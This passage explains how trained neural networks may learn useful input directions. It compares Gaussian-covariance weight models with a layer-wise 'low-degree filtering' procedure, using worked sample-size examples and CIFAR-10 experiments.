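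In the simplest version, the weights are Gaussian and only their covariance matrix is learned. If every covariance is the identity, the model reduces to ordinary random initialisation and its conjugate kernel. If a covariance has only ten large eigenvalues, the layer in effect projects its input onto ten directions and then computes random features of the result. For evenly spread inputs, there are 54 independent harmonics of degree two in ten dimensions, compared with about 308,000 in 784. A projection that keeps the relevant directions can therefore remove most of the width that the lower bounds require.

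Guth and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on CIFAR-10 with networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, so training changes only the weights across channels. The learned weights were approximately Gaussian. New networks with weights drawn from Gaussians with the estimated covariances classified about as well as the trained ones if they were wide enough. Training had mostly changed the covariances and left the random part of the initial weights nearly intact.

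Gaussian weights appear too restrictive a model for trained networks in general. The model also takes its covariances from already trained networks, so it describes the result of learning without explaining how gradient descent finds it.

### Directions selected by the labels

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a way in which training could find such directions. Starting with the raw input as the representation z, their procedure handles each layer as follows:

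- Compute the average of y·z and the average of the matrix y·zzᵀ over the training examples, where y is the label, shifted to have mean zero.
- Keep the direction of the first average and the eigenvectors of the second whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
- Project z onto these directions and feed the result into a wide layer of random neurons, whose outputs become the new z.

Only the output layer is fitted in the usual way, at the end. The procedure approximates the early phase of gradient descent under special conditions: training proceeds one layer at a time, all initial weights are small, and each layer's are much smaller than those of the layer below.

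The filter can isolate the two relevant coordinates when the input consists of 100 random signs and y = x₁x₂. At infinite sample size, the average of y·xxᵀ has only two nonzero entries, at positions (1,2) and (2,1). Its nonzero eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and their eigenvectors involve only coordinates 1 and 2. With n examples, random errors produce spurious eigenvalues of up to about 2√(100/n), or 0.4 for 2,500 examples, so the two true ones stand out. Random features then only have to learn a function of two variables. With the fixed kernel of one ReLU layer, the standard bound for the same target was 3 million examples.

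The single neuron of Yehudai and Shamir is even easier to learn. For Gaussian inputs, the average of y·x points in the direction of w\*, so only a one-dimensional problem remains.

In terms of kernels, the filter selects at each layer the function φ of norm 1 in the current kernel's space that maximises the absolute value of the average of y·φ(x)². The norm still determines what is easy to learn, but the kernel that defines it changes after every layer. Dandi and colleagues prove that the selected functions converge as the random layers become wider, if their eigenvalues are separated from the rest. This is a limit theorem, so it does not give a width that is sufficient.

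They also analyse a target for which depth helps. The target computes about √d hidden quadratic functions of a d-dimensional Gaussian input, combines them in another quadratic function and applies tanh. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to predict better than chance, because the target has degree at least four in the input. The filter finds the hidden functions first and then their combination, using slightly more than d^2.5 examples. For d = 100, d⁴ is 100 million and d^2.5 is 100,000. In simulations with 80 to 140 dimensions, the error fell at about the predicted sample size.

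Dandi and colleagues tested the filter on real images by classifying CIFAR-10 pictures as animals or vehicles. It was consistently more accurate than ridge regression and a network with three random layers. It matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training had just begun, but gradient descent overtook it with enough data and longer training. For convolutional networks, the filters selected in the first layer included the edge and colour detectors that trained networks usually develop. They present these experiments as tests of the mechanism and do not propose the filter as a competitive training method.

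The filter detects only first- and second-order relations between the label and the current representation. If y = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs are random signs, the first- and second-order averages are both zero even with infinite data, so the filter detects nothing at the first layer. In Daniely's setting, labels for x₁x₂ and x₃ would solve the problem, since y is their product. Without such labels, detecting the three-way product would require third-order averages, whose leading directions can be much harder to find than the eigenvectors of a matrix.
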